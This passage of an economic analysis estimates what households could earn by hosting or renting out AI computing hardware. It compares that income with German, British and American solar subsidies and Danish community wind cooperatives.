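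A small share of revenue may still be a fair price for a wall and a power connection. It is better to compare the host's payment with what SPAN saves by using a house instead of building a data center. By the earlier estimate, that saving is about $1 million a year per megawatt, or $12,500 per node, before repairs and hosts' discounts. The host's discount is 9% to 14% of that saving. If SPAN also paid 5% of the node's revenue, the host would get another $9,643 a year in the good case. Together, the two would leave little of the saving for repairs.

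Sunrun's hosts might get a larger share of a smaller amount. Wells Fargo expects hosts to receive roughly $1,000 a year, or $83 a month, well short of the "hundreds of dollars a month" that Sunrun's chief executive has mentioned. If a desktop-sized node draws half a kilowatt and is busy 80% of the time, it would bring in about $14,000 a year at $4 per kilowatt-hour, and the host's $1,000 would be 7% of that. At the gaming card's 96 cents, it would bring in about $3,400, and the host would get 30%.

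Cohen also reports, incorrectly, that SPAN's hosts will receive about $22,000 a year. Komando traced the number to a social media post about a $2,999 desktop computer from Nvidia. The poster expected to save about $1,900 a month in cloud bills by running AI at home. Other people misreported the saving as a payment from Nvidia and linked it to XFRA. Such savings are a real benefit, but the translator can save at most what she already spends on AI.

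### Nanocenter's $2,000 a month

Nanocenter, a San Francisco startup, plans to mount small computers on garage walls and estimates that owners can earn up to $2,000 a month. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Edge Appliance Startup Seeks to Solve the AI Data Center Crisis*, each device uses RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, though the company doesn't specify how many.

A device with one GPU would have to earn $2.74 for every hour of the month, which is less than the median cloud rent but far more than the $1.72 independent owners charge. At $1.72 an hour and 80% utilization, one GPU brings in about $1,005 a month.

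Two GPUs would bring in $2,009 a month, so Nanocenter's estimate is plausible as revenue for a device with two cards and steady customers. A 20% platform cut would leave $1,607, and electricity would reduce that to about $1,460. If the household had bought the cards for $32,000 and they lost 20% of their value a year, that would take off another $533 a month. The household would keep about $925 a month before repairs and tax, less than half the advertised amount.

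A household's earnings therefore depend heavily on who buys the cards. Nanocenter compares its device to solar panels, which homeowners often buy, but its founder, Aaron Peterson, also describes homeowners as hosts. If the company buys the hardware, paying a homeowner $2,000 a month would take nearly all the revenue from two GPUs, and the company would have no reason to give that up. More than 10,000 people have reserved a place in line.

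### Why tokens get cheaper while GPUs get more expensive

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

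Other estimates all show prices falling, but at widely different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

Yet GPU rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the 40% rise in one-year H100 contract prices to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models, open models and computing at newly funded laboratories. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that token costs had fallen nearly 60% since May and that this had increased demand for computing.

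Both trends fit together because customers pay for finished work, while owners rent out hours:

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{rent per GPU-hour}}{\text{tasks per GPU-hour}}$$

If the cost per task falls 13-fold while the rent rises 40%, each GPU-hour must produce about 18 times as many tasks. Smaller models now do what only large ones could do before, and better software gets more tokens from the same chip. (The true figure is probably lower than 18. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance and then lose it to competition, so some of the fall comes out of the developers' profits.)

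Rents rise only if customers' use of AI grows by more than the amount of work each GPU-hour can do. If each GPU-hour does 18 times as much and customers buy 30 times as many tasks, they need about two-thirds more GPU-hours. If they buy only nine times as many tasks, they need half as many GPU-hours, and many GPUs will sit idle. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* expects cheaper AI to keep raising total spending. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The pattern has held for GPUs so far, and an owner is betting that it will continue, which isn't guaranteed.

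### What each trend means for an owner

Token prices don't directly affect an owner who rents out a GPU by the hour. The customer chooses the model and benefits if it becomes more efficient. The owner earns the market rent, which depends on the supply of GPUs and the demand for them.

If the couple kept selling answers from the same model at the same speed and the market price fell 13-fold, their yearly revenue would drop from $5,000 to about $385. They could avoid much of this loss by switching to better models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the most capable models by a year or less, so an old card can take on harder work. Selling less advanced work might also help, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

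New chips can reduce what both kinds of owner earn. If a new GPU does twice as much work as an old one and rents for $1 an hour, few customers will pay more than 50 cents an hour for the old one. A shortage can offset this for a while. Sarı's median rent for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. Over the same period, the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06, despite the shortage.

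Rents can also fall quickly. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reported that H100 rents had dropped 64%, from $8 an hour in late 2024 to as little as $2.85, as more than 300 providers entered the market. That probably overstates the fall for most owners, since an index that Crosley also cites fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 the following June. A 23% drop in nine months would still hurt a household with a loan.

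Suppose the gaming card stays busy 80% of the time but its rent falls by a quarter each year. After running costs, the owner gets $2,743 in the first year, $1,734 in the second, $977 in the third and $409 in the fourth, for a total of $5,863. The owner would have to sell the four-year-old computer for at least $2,137 to recover the original $8,000. If the rent stayed at 72 cents an hour, four years would bring in $10,972.

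Large owners can protect themselves with long contracts in exchange for lower rent. The median rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest data center GPUs, was $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 for customers who reserved it in advance, though these figures come from different sets of providers. Futures contracts, which fix a price today for a later sale, may also become an option. Second Power's *The Spark-Spread, Market Completeness, & DeAI* describes plans by two large exchanges, ICE and CME, to offer futures on GPU rents. In the electricity market, minimum deal sizes and credit checks keep small producers out of futures contracts. One gaming card would surely be too small as well, though a cooperative with 200 machines might have a better chance.

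### Compared with a wage and a share fund

A median full-time job in the US pays roughly $62,000 a year before tax. The gaming card's $1,143 in the good case is a little less than one week of that pay. To replace the $25,000 of work the translator lost, the couple would need 22 such machines, all earning the good-case amount. The machines would cost $176,000 and draw 16.5 kilowatts, more than an XFRA node draws.

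A node in the good case makes $72,196 before tax, which is more than a median wage. But a family that has just lost a wage is unlikely to have the $300,000 needed for one. If it borrowed the money at 12%, it would owe $36,000 in interest in the first year, half the profit, and a bad year could bankrupt it.

The couple could instead put the $8,000 in a broad share fund, which owns small stakes in hundreds or thousands of companies. If it returned 7% a year, somewhat less than the long-run average for American stocks before inflation, they would make $560 a year with almost no work, about half of what the card makes in the good case. The fund can also fall sharply, as American stocks did in 2008, when they lost more than a third of their value. But stocks recovered, whereas an aging GPU normally keeps losing value.

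If the good and bad cases were the only possibilities, the couple would have to be 89% sure of the good one for the card to match the fund on average in its first year, and 72% sure for the node to do so.

The result over four years depends mainly on how the card's rent changes. The fund would turn $8,000 into about $10,490 before tax. If the rent held steady, the couple would collect more than that from customers and still have a computer to sell. If the rent fell by a quarter each year, they would have to sell the computer for about $4,620, or 58% of what they paid, to match the fund. That price looks unlikely for a four-year-old machine bought at the height of a shortage.

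## Who gained from guaranteed payments for rooftop solar?

Renting out a GPU is risky mainly because the rent can fall before the machine has paid for itself. A government could take over that risk by guaranteeing owners a price for many years, as Germany and Britain did for rooftop solar. German households that installed panels between 2009 and 2011 earned good returns at low risk. Most owned their homes, and they tended to be better off than average, while nearly everyone who bought electricity helped pay for the guarantee. Solar households gained about €1,000 a year each. A guarantee for household computing would be much worse value. If market rents halved every year, the guarantee would cost the public about 50% more than the owners gained.

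### How the German tariff worked

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 let people with solar panels sell their power at a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price well above the market price. Owners got the rate in force when they switched their panels on and kept it for 20 years, even if the rate for newcomers later fell. Grid operators had to connect the panels and take their power ahead of power from coal and gas plants, so owners didn't have to find customers. A surcharge on electricity bills covered the extra cost.

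A 5-kilowatt system from early 2010 cost roughly €15,000 and earned a tariff of about 39 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Installing Photovoltaics in Germany* (Andor, Frondel and Vance, 2015) reports that 294 surveyed solar households produced an average of 830 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt in 2013. At that output, the system brings in €1,619 a year, or €1,469 after about €150 in maintenance.

If the household borrowed 80% of the price over 20 years at 4% interest, it would pay the bank €883 a year. At 7.75%, the rate Andor and colleagues give for borrowers with poor credit, it would pay about €1,200. The income would cover either payment. The household would probably have to replace the inverter, which converts the panels' output to household current, once in 20 years for about €1,500. Otherwise the main uncertainty was the weather. Germany had 24% more sunshine in 2011 than in 2013, the least sunny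 of the six years in the data.

Banks lent readily on these terms. By 2012, the state-owned bank KfW was financing half of German solar installations, with loans that typically covered 70% to 80% of the cost. A bank would find it much harder to lend against the gaming computer from the earlier example, because nobody knows what it will rent for in two years.

### What German owners earned

Andor and colleagues compared the returns with the interest on a 20-year German government bond, which lasts as long as the tariff.

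| Year of installation | Average yearly return on solar panels | Government bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 2008 | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| 2009 | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| 2010 | 12.7% | 3.6% |
| 2011 | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| 2012 | 4.5% | 2.5% |

These returns are somewhat too high. Andor and colleagues divide each year's profit by half the purchase price, reasoning that owners gradually get their money back. This gives a 9.6% return for the 5-kilowatt system, while a standard calculation that discounts each year's income gives about 7.5%. The survey also didn't record what households had paid, so the figures rely on a price index. If actual prices were 20% higher or lower than the index, the return on a 2010 system could be anywhere from 8.6% to 18.9%. Even so, the panels clearly returned more than the bond.

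Solar owners had their best years because the government misjudged how fast panels would get cheaper. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Strengthening renewable energy expansion with feed-in tariffs* explains that policymakers have to set the tariff before they know how far it will push down costs. From 2009 to 2011, the cost of an installation fell much faster than the tariff, and owners kept the difference. Germany added more than 7 gigawatts of solar capacity in each year from 2010 to 2012, more than its total capacity at the end of 2008.

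Borrowing raised returns further in the good years. If a system returns 10% and the household borrows 80% of the price at 3.15%, it earns about 37% on its own money. At an interest rate of 7.75%, it earns 19%. For systems installed in 2012, households with poor credit could lose money. The same guaranteed price was therefore worth more to households with good credit.

Andor and colleagues cite an estimate that about one million of Germany's 42 million households had solar panels and together made a profit of about €1 billion a year, an average of about €1,000 each. More than half of the profit went to the 30% of households with the highest incomes. Even under one of the most generous solar programs in the world, the average household with panels earned enough to supplement a salary but far too little to replace one.

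### Who paid in Germany

The surcharge, which also paid for wind and other renewable power, rose from 1.31 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.17 cents in 2015. This raised the annual charge for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours from €46 to €216. The surcharge burdened poor households most, because they spend a larger share of their income on electricity. *The Burden of Germany's Energy Transition* (Frondel, Sommer and Vance, 2015) puts that share at 5.5% for households at risk of poverty in 2012.

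Andor and colleagues put the total net cost of solar panels installed between 2000 and 2014 at €112 billion, or about €5.6 billion a year over 20 years. If households earned about €1 billion a year in profit, they kept less than a fifth of the subsidy. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different studies. But much of the money had to go to panel makers, installers and lenders, and some went to farms and companies with their own panels. A subsidy for household computing would probably also go largely to suppliers, above all Nvidia.

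Two studies measured the effect on inequality. *On the redistributive effects of Germany's feed-in tariff* (Grösche and Schröder, 2011) used a representative household survey to compare incomes with and without the surcharge and the payments to solar owners. All its measures showed the tariff to be "mildly regressive", meaning that it cost poorer households more relative to their income. *The German feed-in tariff revisited* (Winter and Schlesewsky, 2019) did a similar analysis with data from 2010 to 2017, when the surcharge was much higher, and found that the scheme raised measures of income inequality by 1.0% to 2.4%. An increase of that size would move a country's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all), from 0.29 to between 0.293 and 0.297.

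Most of that small effect came from the surcharge, not from the payments to solar owners. Rich and poor households paid nearly the same amount, so the poor paid a larger share of their income. The government could therefore have avoided most of the rise in inequality by funding the tariff from income taxes. Germany dropped the surcharge in July 2022 and has since covered the cost from the federal budget.

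Some supporters consider feed-in tariffs fairer than American tax credits. Michel, in *How the German System of Feed-in Tariffs is More Egalitarian*, points out that a tax credit helps mainly people with higher incomes. A household that owes little tax can't make full use of a credit, whereas a feed-in tariff pays everyone the same price per kilowatt-hour. Michel also writes that panels are abundant in Germany's poorer regions. But Winter and Schlesewsky found that the scheme favored the relatively rich south, especially at the expense of the east.

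### Britain's rush for the tariff

Britain introduced its feed-in tariff in April 2010. *The British Feed-in Tariff for small renewable energy systems* (Grover, 2013) reports that a typical household system cost £10,000 and was expected to return at least 8% a year, with payments that rose with inflation. In three years, owners registered 379,531 installations, nearly all of them household solar panels. By the third year, electricity suppliers were paying out £497 million a year and recovering it from their customers, which added about £6 to the average household's yearly bill.

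Grover matched the installations to census data for 34,090 small areas of England and Wales. The least deprived tenth of these areas had about 40,000 installations and the most deprived tenth about 21,000. He estimated that the poorer half of households received at least £14 million to £27 million a year less than they would have if installations had been spread equally. That is only 3% to 5% of all payments, but the real gap is probably wider, because the data describe neighborhoods and the household with panels in a poor neighborhood may well be one of the richer ones there. *Social equity issues in the distribution of feed-in tariff policy benefits* (Grover and Daniels, 2017) later compared the distribution with perfect equality and found a moderate to high level of inequality.

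As in Germany, panel prices fell faster than officials had expected. The government cut the rate for new systems from about 40 pence per kilowatt-hour to between 9 and 21 pence, and before each cut people hurried to register at the old rate. These rushes may favor the rich, who can raise the money and find an installer quickly. Grover cites evidence from Australia, which paid households a rebate on new panels and doubled it in 2007, setting off a rush that lasted until the program closed. The share of successful applicants who lived in the poorest quarter of areas fell from 25% in the program's first two years to 11% in its last two.

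Britain closed the tariff to new systems at the end of March 2019. In *Distributed local energy*, Collier, House and colleagues (2022) start from that date and ask what makes people install panels without the tariff.

### Net metering and the Californian dispute

Most American states instead used net metering, under which each kilowatt-hour a household exports cancels one that it buys later. If the retail price is 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that exports 10 kilowatt-hours at noon and buys 10 back in the evening saves $3. The utility might have bought those 10 kilowatt-hours on the wholesale market at noon for a total of 50 cents.

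Under net metering, unlike a feed-in tariff, the value of the power follows the retail price, which can change, so the owner's income is less certain. Net metering also has no separate surcharge that shows what the subsidy costs. Retail prices include the cost of power lines, which stays about the same however much power flows through them. When solar owners buy less from the grid, they contribute less to that cost, and the utility has to raise its prices for everyone.

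A 2017 draft of *Welfare and Redistribution in Residential Electricity Markets with Solar Power*, by Feger, Pavanini and Radulescu, gives the example of a Swiss household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year and pays 500 francs toward the grid, at 0.1 francs per kilowatt-hour. It installs panels that produce 6,000 kilowatt-hours, but it can use only about a fifth of that itself, because the rest comes when it needs little power. It then buys 1,200 fewer kilowatt-hours, so its grid payment falls by 24%, to 380 francs, even though it still needs the grid every night. In the canton of Bern, households with panels had incomes 45% higher than those without.

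The final version of the study, Feger, Pavanini and Radulescu (2022), gives governments some reason to keep rewarding solar owners through the price of electricity. Using data on 165,000 Swiss households, it compares installation subsidies with higher prices per kilowatt-hour as ways of reaching a target for solar power. Higher prices make it more attractive to produce one's own power. They cost less per panel than subsidies and were easier on poorer households, presumably because richer households use more electricity and so pay more of the increase. But they also caused a larger total loss of welfare.

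In California, estimates differ on whether rooftop solar raises costs for other customers. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents utility customers, estimated that rooftop solar would shift $8.5 billion of costs to customers without panels in 2024. The economist Richard McCann, working for the state's solar industry association, estimated that it would save all customers $1.5 billion that year.

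The $10 billion gap comes largely from two choices. The Public Advocates Office counts the full retail price of the power that solar owners no longer buy and subtracts what the utilities save by not supplying it. McCann argues that a family that uses its own solar power is no more subsidized than one that buys a more efficient refrigerator. He also credits solar owners for the power plants and lines that utilities did not have to build over the previous two decades because of rooftop solar.

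McCann's second point has some merit for older panels, which helped meet demand on hot afternoons. It is much weaker for new ones, because California now often has more solar power at midday than it can use. So new panels under the old rules probably shifted costs to other customers, though the amount depends heavily on the assumptions.

California's regulators largely sided with the critics. They cut the payment for exported power by about 75% for households that applied after April 2023. Households responded by keeping more of their power. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025) reports that 57% of new residential solar systems in California included a battery in 2024, up from 14% a year earlier. Owners who applied in time keep the old terms for 20 years, and projects under those terms are still being built. Such projects made up more than 70% of California's new commercial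 systems in the last quarter of 2025, according to SEIA (2026), the American solar industry's trade association.

### Was it income, or owning a roof?

Solar owners are richer than average partly because most of them own a house. Home ownership also matters for hosting SPAN's node, which needs an outside wall, but it matters less for a gaming computer, which needs only a power outlet.

The best American evidence comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, or Berkeley Lab. In *Residential Solar-Adopter Income and Demographic Trends*, Forrester, Barbose and colleagues (2024) combined the addresses of 4.1 million solar homes with estimates of each household's income. The median household that installed panels in 2023 had an income of $115,000, compared with these groups:

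| Comparison group | Median income | Solar households' lead |
|---|---|---|
| All US households | $75,000 | 53% |
| Households that own their home | $94,000 | 23% |
| Homeowners, weighted toward states with more solar | $107,000 | 7% |

Homeownership therefore accounts for almost half of the $40,000 gap, and the popularity of solar in rich states such as California accounts for another third, leaving only $8,000. In the newer Berkeley Lab data, which use slightly different income estimates, median income fell from $132,000 for households that installed panels in 2023 to $122,000 for those that did so in 2024, still 39% above the median in their counties.

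The pattern was similar in Germany. Andor and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of having panels, holding the others constant. Owning one's home raised it by 5.6 percentage points, and living in a one- or two-family house by 5.1. A middle-to-high income raised it by only 2.9 points compared with the lowest income group, and the effect of the very highest incomes was not statistically significant. Living in the sunny south raised it more than any of these, by nearly 10 points.

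This doesn't make the outcome fair to renters, and people usually need a good income or family money to buy a house. Forrester and colleagues also found that solar owners differ from their neighbors more in home value than in income, which suggests that savings and other wealth matter more than pay. Households headed by people aged 25 to 35 were underrepresented among solar owners. They are close in age to the group whose hiring has fallen most in the American payroll data.

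Income still affects who benefits from rooftop solar when everyone can shop in the same place. *Unequal Uptake* examined an American website where households compare offers from solar installers. Low-income households were 25% less likely to buy than high-income households, and their expected consumer surplus (what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price) was 53% lower. Differences in demand explained the whole gap, not better prices for high-income customers.

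### Leasing and "rent-a-roof"

Solar companies offered panels to people who couldn't afford to buy them. In the US, a company such as Sunrun installs and owns the system, and the household pays a monthly lease or a price per kilowatt-hour, which is meant to cost it less than its old bill. British "rent-a-roof" companies usually charged the household nothing. The household used whatever power it could during the day, and the company collected the feed-in tariff for 25 years.

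Leasing did widen access. In Forrester and colleagues' data, the lowest-income solar households were almost twice as likely as the highest-income ones to have a company-owned system. They cite earlier Berkeley Lab research finding that leasing led lower-income households to install panels when they otherwise would not have. Among all American homes that installed panels, the share with company-owned systems rose from 26% in 2023 to 43% in 2024.

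The alternative for a household without savings is a loan, which is expensive. Berkeley Lab found a median price of $4.70 per watt for systems bought with a loan and $3.50 for those bought with cash, partly because installers add the lender's fees to the price. At those prices, a borrower pays about $8,600 more for a typical 7.2-kilowatt system, before interest.

Under a lease, the company that owns the panels gets the subsidy. Suppose a British rent-a-roof company put £10,000 of panels on a house in 2010 and they produced 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At the top tariff of 41.3 pence per kilowatt-hour, the company collected £1,239 a year. If the family used a third of the power and would otherwise have paid 13 pence per kilowatt-hour for it, they saved £130 a year. The family therefore got about a tenth of the combined £1,369, although the company also had to pay for the panels.

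The UK government thought these companies were getting too much. In late 2011, it proposed a separate rate for owners of panels at several sites. It settled on a rate a fifth below the standard one for owners of 25 or more installations.

When a US household leases its panels, the leasing company claims the tax credit, and the household benefits only if competition forces the company to charge less. The credit for households that buy their own panels expired at the end of 2025, while leasing companies could still claim a separate one for some new systems. For a while, then, federal policy has favored leasing companies over households that own their panels.

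Aid for poorer households can work without a leasing company. In 2007, California began a $2.2 billion solar program that reserved a tenth of its money for people with low incomes. PV Tech's *Berkeley Lab suggests subsidies remain driver of solar adoption* reports that about 80% of the lower-income households helped by two state programs would not have installed panels without the aid.

A household's share can be small when a company runs the equipment, as Sunrun's battery customers show. Utilities pay Sunrun to release power from home batteries when the grid is short, and Sunrun passes part of the payment on to customers. Sunrun (2026) reports that more than 106,000 customers took part in 2025 and earned over $17 million, or about $160 each. Many joined during the year, so a full year would probably pay more. The batteries supplied nearly 18 million kilowatt-hours, so customers earned about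 94 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a good price, but the average battery released only about 170 kilowatt-hours in the year. Sunrun did not disclose how much of the utilities' money it kept.

### Why computing is different from solar power

A guaranteed price would let GPU owners borrow from a bank against the income, as it did for solar owners. At first it would probably also attract similar people, those with savings, good credit and time to read the rules. Renters could take part more easily than they could in solar, because a small machine doesn't require owning a roof.

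The large difference between solar panels and GPUs is how long they last. Solar panels work for 20 to 30 years, and their returns depend heavily on that lifespan. Andor and colleagues calculated that a German system from 2012 returns 4.5% a year if it lasts 20 years, but 1.2% if it lasts 15. A GPU's owner may have to earn back its price in four years.

A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel installed in 2010 is as useful as one from a new panel, and a cheap meter can count it, whereas an hour on a 2020 GPU is worth much less than an hour on a 2026 one. If the government paid the same for every GPU-hour, people would buy the cheapest card that qualified. If it paid per token, they could run a tiny model all day to produce text that nobody wants. The government would need to test machines and set a separate price for each type, or pay only for work that a customer had ordered.

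Guaranteeing customers for household computing would be difficult too. The German grid could mix a household's power with everyone else's, but a company buying computing cares which machine does the work, how reliable it is and who might see the data. To copy the German rule, a government would have to make cloud companies send jobs to household machines first, or buy the computing itself, perhaps for universities.

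The solar tariffs also benefited people who had no panels. Solar power replaced some power from coal and gas. Germeshausen's *Effects of Attribute-Based Regulation on Technology Adoption* sets out the usual economic argument for a feed-in tariff, which also includes learning by doing. Manufacturers get better at making panels as they make more of them, so early buyers lower the price for later ones. According to Feger and colleagues' 2017 draft, the production cost of panels fell from about $7 per watt in the early 2000s to about 50 cents in 2015. Germany's €112 billion looks much better spent if it caused even part of that fall.

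Household GPUs would bring little of this benefit. If a million households bought gaming cards at $6,000 each, they would spend $6 billion, about 5% of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in during the three months to late October 2026. Nvidia would therefore learn very little from the extra sales. During a shortage, the extra demand would push prices up. Supporters could point to other public benefits, such as less dependence on a few data center companies. These may be real, but they are hard to value.

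### What a guaranteed price for computing would cost

Suppose the government guarantees the owner of the $8,000 gaming computer today's rent of 72 cents an hour for four years. Customers use the machine 80% of the time, as in the earlier good case, so the owner receives $5,046 a year. The market rent halves every year, and the public pays the difference between the market rent and the guaranteed rent.

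| Year | Market rent per hour | Market value of the work | Owner receives | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 cents | $5,046 | $5,046 | $0 |
| 2 | 36 cents | $2,523 | $5,046 | $2,523 |
| 3 | 18 cents | $1,261 | $5,046 | $3,785 |
| 4 | 9 cents | $631 | $5,046 | $4,415 |
| Total | | $9,461 | $20,184 | $10,723 |

More generally, a guarantee of $n$ years costs the public

$$n - 2\left(1 - 2^{-n}\right)$$

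times one year's payment. For four years, this is 2.125 times, or 53% of everything the owner receives. For a 20-year guarantee like Germany's, it is 18 times, or 90%.

The owner gains less than the public pays. Electricity, internet and repairs cost $1,294 a year, and the computer may be worth nothing after four years. In that case, the owner's profit is $7,008, or $1,752 a year, before tax and any marketplace fees. If the government gave the household the $10,723 directly, the household would gain 53% more. The $3,715 difference covers the loss the machine would make at market rents. In the fourth year, the machine would use nearly 13 cents of electricity an hour to do work worth 9 cents.

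Halving is only one possible rate of decline. Rents for many GPUs rose in 2026, and if they stayed at today's level, the guarantee would cost nothing. The price of AI work of a given quality, however, has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the government guaranteed that price instead, subsidies would make up 73% of the payments over four years. A lower guarantee, just high enough to repay a loan, would cost less and still protect households from the worst outcome.

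The government would also have to cut the rate for newcomers as the market price fell. With one cut a year, a household that registered in December would get twice the rate of one that registered in January, and the rush to register before the cut would be far worse than Britain's. Monthly cuts of 5.6% would avoid most of this, but buyers would have to act quickly whenever they found a machine in stock.

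For a million households, the subsidy would reach $4.4 billion in the fourth year. To cover that, a surcharge on AI services, modeled on the German one, would have to be 2% if customers spent $220 billion a year on them. It would fall partly on companies that had replaced workers with AI, so it is a better choice than a surcharge on electricity. But those companies could pass the cost on to their customers, and the translator would also pay it whenever she used AI for work. Using income taxes instead would shift more of the bill to people with high incomes, but also to people who still live mainly on wages.

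The guarantee could help machine owners only while many other people had no machine. If every household had one and all paid equally for the scheme, each would pay $10,723 over four years to receive $10,723, and would still lose $3,715 on the machine.

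## What happened to community-owned wind farms and data centers?

People who can't afford a machine, or don't want to risk buying one alone, can pool their money. Danes have done this with wind turbines since the 1970s, and German cooperative banks did it with data centers from 1963. Many Danish owners earned good returns, but the typical stake was small, and later wind farms usually had far fewer owners. The cooperatives that have lasted best sell electricity or heat to their own members, who gain through lower bills. A community inference center would probably also be safest selling to its own members, but then it couldn't save them more than they already spend on AI.

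### How Danish wind cooperatives worked

After the oil crisis of 1973, many Danes saw wind power as an alternative to both imported oil and nuclear power. Gorroño-Albizu, Sperling and Djørup (2019), in *The past, present and uncertain future of community energy in Denmark*, describe how a typical project began in the 1980s. A few residents called a public meeting, often before they had chosen a site or worked out the costs, and invited everyone nearby to buy shares. They needed many buyers because the law limited ownership. Owners had to live within a set distance of the turbine, and from 1985 they could buy only enough shares to roughly match their household's electricity use. With shares of 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a household that used 5,000 could buy about five.

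The state made these shares attractive. From 1979 it paid 30% of the price of a turbine, then gradually reduced the subsidy and ended it in 1989. Utilities had to connect the turbines and buy their power, and from the early 1990s they had to pay 85% of the retail price. Income from a few shares was largely tax-free, and cooperatives registered as partnerships for the tax advantages. Members still bore the risk of calm weather and breakdowns, but they didn't have to look for customers. By the usual estimates, 100,000 to 150,000 households held shares at the peak around 2000, or roughly one Danish household in 20.

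### What Middelgrunden pays its members

The best-known wind cooperative owns half of Middelgrunden, a row of 20 turbines built in 2000 in the sea 3.5 kilometers from Copenhagen's harbor. The city's utility built the other half. According to EPRI's *Middelgrundens Vindmøllelaug I/S*, the cooperative sold 40,500 shares at 4,250 kroner (€567) each, or €23 million in total. At first only people in the area could join, but a change in the law opened membership to all Danes. Even so, residents of greater Copenhagen hold 90% of the shares, according to MIT's *Copenhagen, Denmark*.

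Members paid the full price upfront, and the bylaws forbid the cooperative from borrowing. The Middelgrunden Wind Turbine Cooperative explains that this protects members, because partners in a Danish partnership are liable for all its debts. If the turbines had failed, members would have lost their stakes but would not have owed a bank anything.

A board member said in the Green Economy Coalition's article *People power* that members had recovered their money and were getting "about seven percent every year". The cooperative has 7,763 partners, according to its *Nyhedsbrev 2026* (Christiansen, Jørgensen et al., 2026), so the average partner has 5.2 shares, which originally cost about €3,000 in total. If the 7% refers to the original price, that partner gets about €207 a year. At that rate, a household would have needed 630 shares, costing €357,000, to earn €25,000 a year, which is close to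 what the translator in the earlier example lost.

The cooperative has proved durable. It started with about 8,500 members and has lost only 9% of them in 25 years. The Danish Energy Agency has extended the license for the cooperative's ten turbines to the end of 2050, when they would be 50 years old.

### Bigger turbines, fewer owners

Between 1985 and 2000, Denmark relaxed and then abolished its limits on where wind farm owners could live and how many shares they could buy. The usual explanation is that turbines had become too expensive for the neighbors. Middelgrunden cost its members €1.15 million per megawatt. At that price, the 72.6-megawatt wind farm that opened at Nørhede-Hjortmose in 2013 would have cost €83 million, and about 28,000 people would have had to put in €3,000 each. Twenty-two investors started the project, and the official register lists 19 owners.

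Government policy favored larger owners in other ways too. From 1985 the government ordered the power utilities to build wind farms, first on land and later at sea. It then awarded large offshore sites by tender, and big energy companies won every one. Planning rules for onshore turbines became stricter, while subsidies for replacing old turbines encouraged larger investors to buy them. Support also became less generous after 2000, when new turbines no longer received the old guaranteed price. The cooperatives' share of Danish wind capacity fell from around 50% in the 1980s and early 1990s to 20% later, according to P2P Foundation, a weak source.

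Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues estimate that citizens still owned 52% of wind capacity at the end of 2016, or 67% without the large offshore farms, so they reject the idea that utilities and professional developers simply took over. But they define citizens generously, counting any owner with ten turbines or fewer, including a rich farmer with several. Individuals owned 23% to 41% of capacity and groups only 11% to 30%. The ranges are wide because the type of citizen owner is unknown for about a fifth of all capacity. Most of the groups were also small. More than 60% of jointly owned wind companies had five shareholders or fewer, and less than 20% had more than 50.

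Danish citizens kept much of the country's wind power, but far fewer of them owned a share of it. The same could easily happen to household computing if a law specified the type of owner but not the number. The citizens' share was also at risk, because turbines providing 1,711 of their 2,747 megawatts were at least 15 years old by 2018. If large investors replaced all of those turbines, citizens would own only 20% of the 2016 total capacity.

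Large turbines can still be broadly owned. At Thyborøn-Harboøre on the west coast, a cooperative with 600 to 700 local members put up four turbines in 2002 and 2003. Its success encouraged a second project, and in 2017 about 1,400 residents became owners of 55% of four much larger turbines. They sold the other 45% to the local customer-owned electricity company. In nearby Hvide Sande, a local foundation owns 80% of three turbines and uses the income to help pay for a harbor expansion, so residents can benefit without buying shares.

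### Why the 20% rule failed

In December 2008, the Danish parliament passed a law to bring local residents back into wind farm ownership. Developers had to offer them at least 20% of each new wind farm at cost. Those living within 4.5 kilometers had first choice, followed by everyone else in the municipality.

Energistyrelsen evaluated the rule as of July 2011 and found that it had only partly worked. The shares had sold in more than half of the projects, but often to a few large investors, and in some projects hardly anyone bought them. People within 4.5 kilometers could buy many shares ahead of residents farther away, so one wealthy neighbor could buy a large part of them. Developers also had no financial reason to advertise the offer. If a share sold for €500 but was worth €700 to the developer, the developer lost €200 on each sale. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues add that people who oppose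 a wind farm don't want shares in it, and that the offer came too late for residents to influence the plans.

A later review by Denmark's energy agency, Energistyrelsen, suggested phasing out the rule, and in 2019 the government agreed with other parties to abolish it. Developers now pay close neighbors a yearly bonus instead. The climate minister explained in a written answer to parliament that the bonus depends on the plant's output but doesn't require neighbors to become co-owners and take on the risks. According to the climate ministry, it goes to homes at a distance of four to eight times the turbine's height. For a 150-meter turbine, that means 600 to 1,200 meters.

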